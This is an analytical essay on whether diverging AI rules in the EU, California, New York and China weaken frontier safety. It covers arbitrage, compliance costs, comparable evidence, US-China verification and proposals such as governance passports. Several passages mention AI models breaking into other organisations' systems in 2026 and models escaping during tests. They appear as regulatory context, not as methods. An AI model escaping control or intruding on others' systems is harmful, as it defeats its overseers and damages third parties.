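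The declaration could bring the signatories' policies closer together if the working groups produce common security requirements. Six of the Network's ten members signed at the start, so the requirements might eventually influence how those six test models. The requirements would also push the signatories further from China, whose foreign ministry responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive groups. TC260 already lists the loss of foreign chips and software among its AI risks, so Chinese officials will probably see the declaration as part of the danger they are regulating against.

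Singapore signed seven weeks after Tan's speech. The two positions are compatible, because a country can diversify its chip suppliers and still compare test methods with Beijing. They will be harder to reconcile if the working groups move on to export controls.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have the most limited official channel. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. EconoTimes reported that China had scheduled a meeting of Xi, Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for 19 November 2026, four days after the San Francisco announcement. No published agreement from 2026 appears to commit Washington and Beijing to exchange test results or to warn each other about an escaped model.

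## Whether divergence weakens safety at the frontier

Different rules in the EU, California and China would make the most capable AI models more dangerous if developers used the differences to avoid safety work, or if governments missed a danger because each knew only part of it. The differences alone don't make models more dangerous, because all three could regulate frontier AI well in different ways. Critics of divergence make four main arguments.

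| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | Strict rules are expensive, and developers can move to places with weak ones | The riskiest work moves to the weakest regime |
| Duplication | Each regime requires its own compliance work, and the people who do it would otherwise work on safety | Each extra regime makes models less safe |
| Incomparable evidence | Regulators collect different tests and reports, and some dangers show only when someone combines them | Regulators miss dangers they could have seen together |
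| Unverifiable restraint | A government will restrain its developers only if it can check that rivals do the same, and different rules prevent it from checking | Nobody holds back |

### Moving to the weakest regime

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares developers who exploit differences between countries' rules to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax, and fears a race to the bottom on safety. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds that companies could operate from a permissive country and reach strict ones through intermediaries.

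OpenAI has used the same premise for a different purpose. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of the industry's arguments, the company warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest requirements could harm American security. If developers do move, that alone doesn't show whether governments should align their rules, as Marwala wants, or relax them.

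There is little evidence that frontier developers move to escape regulation. Marwala gives no example. Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, forecasts that some development will relocate as the gap between the EU and the United States widens. Finance offers a possible precedent. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of digital tokens shifted to Europe after American regulators signalled stricter enforcement in July 2017. Its explanation for such a shift depends on low relocation costs, whereas a frontier developer would have to move its researchers and find new data centres.

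An AI developer would also gain less by moving than the argument assumes. The AI Act can bind providers wherever they are, so a company that wants European customers cannot escape the law by leaving Europe. It can still follow the letter of the Act while getting around as much of it as possible, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls "avoision". A developer can also keep a product out of Europe or launch it there later, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that privacy rules already have this effect. Withholding or delaying a product deprives Europeans of it but doesn't make it more dangerous elsewhere.

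The argument is much stronger for models that nobody sells. A law on sales doesn't cover a research model that stays inside the company, so the location of the laboratory matters more. Some of the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were internal research models. If one country regulated internal research strictly and another ignored it, a developer could train its riskiest models in the second and still sell its less risky ones in both. The argument is also stronger for developers that don't sell in every large market. The leading American companies don't offer their models in mainland China, and a Chinese developer without European customers has little reason to worry about EU rules.

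A shared law would not end arbitrage either. The EU's member states run their own regulatory sandboxes for AI, all governed by the AI Act. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers will seek out the ones they think are less strict.

### The cost of complying twice

Uncoordinated rules could raise compliance costs and weaken governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. There are many estimates of compliance costs, but most concern companies like Lanyard.

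*Red Teaming AI Policy* and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both report that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Both also put the cost at up to 17%, but one paper treats this as an addition to development costs and the other as a share of a system's total expense. Adding €170,000 for compliance to a €1 million budget increases it by 17%, but compliance then makes up only 14.5% of the total. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study, and the EU adopted the final Act three years later. A newsletter article, *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, gives a later estimate by Germany's statistical office.

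For frontier developers, the best-known cost figures come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) compares official estimates with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which Rinehart asked to act as compliance officers. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) then applies a similar method to an early version of New York's RAISE Act.

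| Rules | Estimate | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for a high-risk system | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year | German statistical office |
| Proposed US reporting rule for advanced models | 333 hours a year for each company | Commerce Department, if 15 companies share 5,000 hours |
| The same US rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three language models |
| New York's bill in June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Language models |

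All of these figures are estimates, not records of what a company spent. Industry groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low, and Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate. But ChatGPT's estimate for the reporting rule was below the official one, and the government audit Rinehart cites found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million while another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. The New York estimate also includes outside audits, a requirement legislators later dropped.

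Even the highest estimates are small for a frontier developer. At $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart quotes, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which New York starts to treat a developer as large. The EU's Code of Practice gives no cost figure, and its risk assessments could well take far more work than a state filing.

The duplication argument should also count only the extra work that a second regime creates after a company has complied with the first. If a developer spent 2,000 hours on a safety framework for the EU and another 200 adapting it for California, divergence would have added 200 hours. Nobody appears to have measured this for a frontier developer. The extra work is probably small between California and New York, whose laws are now similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the remaining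 differences, including New York's registration programme for developers. The gap could widen again without a legislative vote, because New York's regulator can write its own rules, while California's officials can only recommend changes to legislators.

A shortage of experts would be a better argument than a shortage of money for the claim that divergence weakens safety. If only five people at a company understand its tests for biological weapons risk, and six governments each want a week of their time, the company would lose 30 person-weeks of expert work that it could not quickly replace, even with more money. Some of that time might improve safety if an official's questions exposed a weak test. The harm comes from governments repeating each other's questions, and a shared written record would prevent much of that.

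### Evidence that regulators can't compare

Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a discussion in which experts wanted governments to share terms and benchmarks, especially a common way to tell a near miss from a failure. A developer might report two near misses to the AI Office and a third, more serious case to California. Each office would see isolated problems, while an official with all three reports might recognise a pattern.

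Regulators lose the most information when developers sell in different markets. A company that reports to both Brussels and Sacramento at least knows about all its own incidents. If a Chinese developer and an American one had the same accident, Beijing and Washington might each learn of only one, and no regulator would know that the developers shared a flaw. Similarly, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a gap that recurs across developers' published safety frameworks may show that the safety methods themselves are immature. Officials can see such a gap only if they can read every developer's framework.

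Different laws are not the main reason that evidence is hard to compare, though. In the first joint test, for example, the gap between the American and Singaporean mathematics scores had nothing to do with law, and the institutes nearly closed it by sharing code and logs. Governments could make incident reports easier to compare by agreeing on common fields, while keeping their own deadlines and penalties.

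### Restraint that rivals can't check

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, criticised President Biden's AI order for restricting American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the remark as an example of how competition with China becomes an argument against regulation at home. The argument is that if the United States slows its developers and China doesn't, the slowdown hurts the United States and the world still gets the dangerous model.

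This is the most serious of the four arguments because, when rules diverge, the safety of a frontier model in one country depends on trust between rivals. But identical laws would not solve the problem. If China copied California's SB 53 word for word, American officials could still suspect that a Chinese military laboratory was ignoring it. They would need a way to observe the laboratory's work. A shared definition of the dangerous capability would help, since neither country can check a promise that they interpret differently.

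The US and Chinese governments are still at an early stage in their dialogue on AI safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described relations in August as getting worse. By November, according to the Brookings event announcement *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, the governments were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents. The channel would let one side warn the other about an escaped model, but not check whether the other had kept a promise not to train such a model. Neither government appears to have published the channel's terms.

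### The case for living with different rules

Other writers think that governments can tolerate divergence or even benefit from it. They also have four main arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Brussels effect | Developers need the strictest large market, and separate versions for other markets cost too much | The strictest rules protect everyone |
| Experiment | Nobody knows which rules work, and different rules have different results | Governments learn faster |
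| Lock-in | Any early framework will contain mistakes, and a shared one is harder to change | Several frameworks limit the damage |
| A short list | Most differences concern local matters, and only a few risks cross borders | Governments need to agree only on those risks |

Fattahi relies on the Brussels effect when describing EU requirements as the "de facto ceiling for global operations". The effect depends on whether a company can limit its compliance to Europe. A developer usually tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, before release, so a European duty to test also protects users in Toronto. But it can easily send an incident report only to Brussels, or label AI-generated images in only one country. Europe's influence is therefore likely to be strong on testing but weak on reporting.

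At the frontier, the effect reaches only developers that want European customers, and Europe's power over models that developers keep in-house is disputed. Published safety frameworks are the clearest example of a common practice, but it is unclear whether the effect produced them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the EU or California required them, so both governments may have borrowed the idea from the companies.

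The argument that divergent laws serve as experiments works well for ordinary AI. If Quebec requires employers to tell applicants about automated decisions and a neighbouring province doesn't, researchers can compare complaints in the two places. Frontier AI offers few such comparisons because only a handful of companies build these models, the worst outcomes are rare, and one company may be subject to several laws at once. If OpenAI had no serious incident in 2027, nobody could tell whether Europe's five-day reporting deadline, New York's 72-hour deadline or luck was responsible. Governments could still learn which reports arrive on time, which are useful to officials, and whether Illinois's audits uncover problems that companies missed.

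A single framework risks locking in a mistake, but separate governments can also spread one by copying each other. New York adopted California's compute threshold, which probably leaves out some of the best models, so two states now have to correct it. A single framework with a fixed review date might be easier to repair than several that imitate one another. Participants in the Brookings discussion also raised the risk of a lowest common denominator, in which governments agree on a text because it requires little of anyone. ISO/IEC 42001 shows how this can happen, since it lets each company set its own limits.

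### Should governments embrace fragmentation?

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, defends divergence more bluntly. It describes 2025 as the year when the debate turned from a single global approach to fragmentation. According to the article, AI governance will emerge mainly where organisations use the technology, such as in banks deciding on credit, laboratories developing diagnostics and city governments setting budgets, and companies that learn to work with many sets of rules will shape AI's future.

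Much of this is convincing. A banking regulator knows more about unfair lending than a summit of heads of state does, and can act without waiting for one. Health authorities are likely to be the first to notice when a hospital tool causes harm.

Opponents have several good replies. The article is explicitly about adopting AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so its reasoning does not extend to a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has adopted it. Fragmentation can also be real without being desirable. Embracing it may strengthen the largest developers, as United Nations University warns, because they can best afford the lawyers needed to work with dozens of regimes. Finally, local expertise doesn't rule out international rules. National regulators supervise banks, but they work from the Basel Accords, which partly align how much capital banks must hold.

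### Protocols, passports and a short list

Several proposals would connect national laws without replacing them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, that every AI system carry a machine-readable file, which they compare to a nutrition label. National laws would still determine what is acceptable, but regulators everywhere would have the same measurements. The file would include at least two measures of fairness, one overall and one for subgroups, along with the system's energy use and the sources of its training data.

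With the file, Lanyard could send one set of bias results to regulators in Berlin and Ottawa, and each could apply its own limit. Wasi and colleagues don't expect a treaty to spread the idea, and point instead to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became common after the American government required it in its contracts. They also acknowledge the limits of their other model, the ISO standard that helped companies follow Europe's privacy law. It covers how a company manages security, but an AI file has to describe a model's behavior, which can change with a new prompt.

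The problem for frontier safety is the choice of measurements. Information about fairness, energy use and data sources doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A standard format makes a good result easier to share but doesn't improve it. Developers could add a field for weapons risk, but governments would first have to agree on how to test for it.

Marwala proposes that countries recognise one another's certificates for systems that meet a strong technical standard, developed by an inclusive body such as ISO and backed by the UN and the G20. Mutual recognition requires a precise test with a definite result, as Singapore's device labels show, and no such test exists for dangerous capabilities. Völkerrechtsblog suggests following EU privacy law, under which the Commission can declare another country's protection adequate. This approach looks unpromising for the United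 States, which has no comprehensive AI law to assess. The EU's Court of Justice has also twice struck down such decisions on American data protection.

Marwala's other idea, a "governance passport", is more promising. It would be an auditable record of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model, and companies would need one to enter a market. Unlike a certificate, a passport could work for governments that disagree, since each would read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion. It would still depend on what the developer wrote in it, and a model that never goes on sale would not need one.

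The narrowest proposals cover only thresholds, tests and incident reports. More than 30 countries have signed a call, launched by Finland and Norway in September 2026, for mandatory testing before release, common standards and incident reporting, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The signatories also propose exploring an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a danger threshold. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), the NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests a similar evaluation framework under the UN and a mechanism for connecting national rules, and expects the work to take several years.

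Komaitis supports the tests and reports but does not want a single institution to be responsible for them. Governments already depend on a few companies for evidence about frontier models, and Komaitis would rather build expertise in many places, connected by common standards, as engineers did with the internet. But network owners had a strong reason to adopt the internet's protocols, because ignoring them meant being cut off, while a developer that ignores a protocol for incident reports loses nothing unless a government punishes it.

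The companies might support a short list, but they haven't settled on one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI ask of regulators and finds varied proposals without clear rules. Tests still look like the easiest place for rivals to start, though governments that already share secrets could agree on a form for incident reports even sooner.

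### What the measures of fragmentation count

Most attempts to measure fragmentation count documents or sort them by subject. Fattahi, for example, reports that more than 70 countries have AI strategies but only about 27 have binding laws specific to AI. These figures show that most of these governments still rely on soft measures, but not whether the binding laws conflict.

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, which the non-profit published jointly with Microsoft, offers three tools:

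- The Stack arranges governance documents from abstract declarations at the top to technical standards at the bottom.
- The Map adds subjects such as transparency, so readers can see where documents cluster and where there are none.
- "Anchors and Hooks" traces how one document builds on another.

Brookings reports that the Stack has grown from 8 layers to 15. This is evidence that the field is more crowded, but not necessarily more fragmented, because a new technical standard can connect two laws that previously had nothing in common. The toolkit describes the Map as far from exhaustive.

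Participants in the Brookings discussion thought divergence was mostly about language and infrastructure, not underlying goals. They hoped that mappings to the NIST framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show companies that complying with one largely satisfies the others. The loose matches in the GOVERN 1 row of the AI Verify crosswalk are a reason to doubt that. Participants also drew a more useful distinction between interoperability, which technical systems need in order to exchange information, and compatibility, which is all that laws need for different policies to coexist.

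The largest study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), piloted the use of language models to sort more than 950 governance documents by risk, sector and other categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current results use a snapshot from March 2026. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the risks with the least coverage include those from several AI systems interacting. This gap matters because companies are already deploying agents that interact with other agents.

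However, two frameworks can cover the same topic without being compatible. The EU's Code and California's law would both count as covering incidents, although they require reports on very different events. The study's archive also includes documents from the United States and elsewhere, so a risk could look well covered worldwide just because American legislators had written many bills about it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes fixed categories for comparing regulation, which would help researchers track changes in the law when governments revoke orders or withdraw proposals.

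Researchers could better measure the effect of divergence at the frontier by following one model through several jurisdictions. They could record how many hours the developer spent on each additional regulator, how much of the earlier evidence that regulator accepted, and which dangers only one regulator learned about. The developer would have to open its files to them, and no company appears to have done so for such a study.
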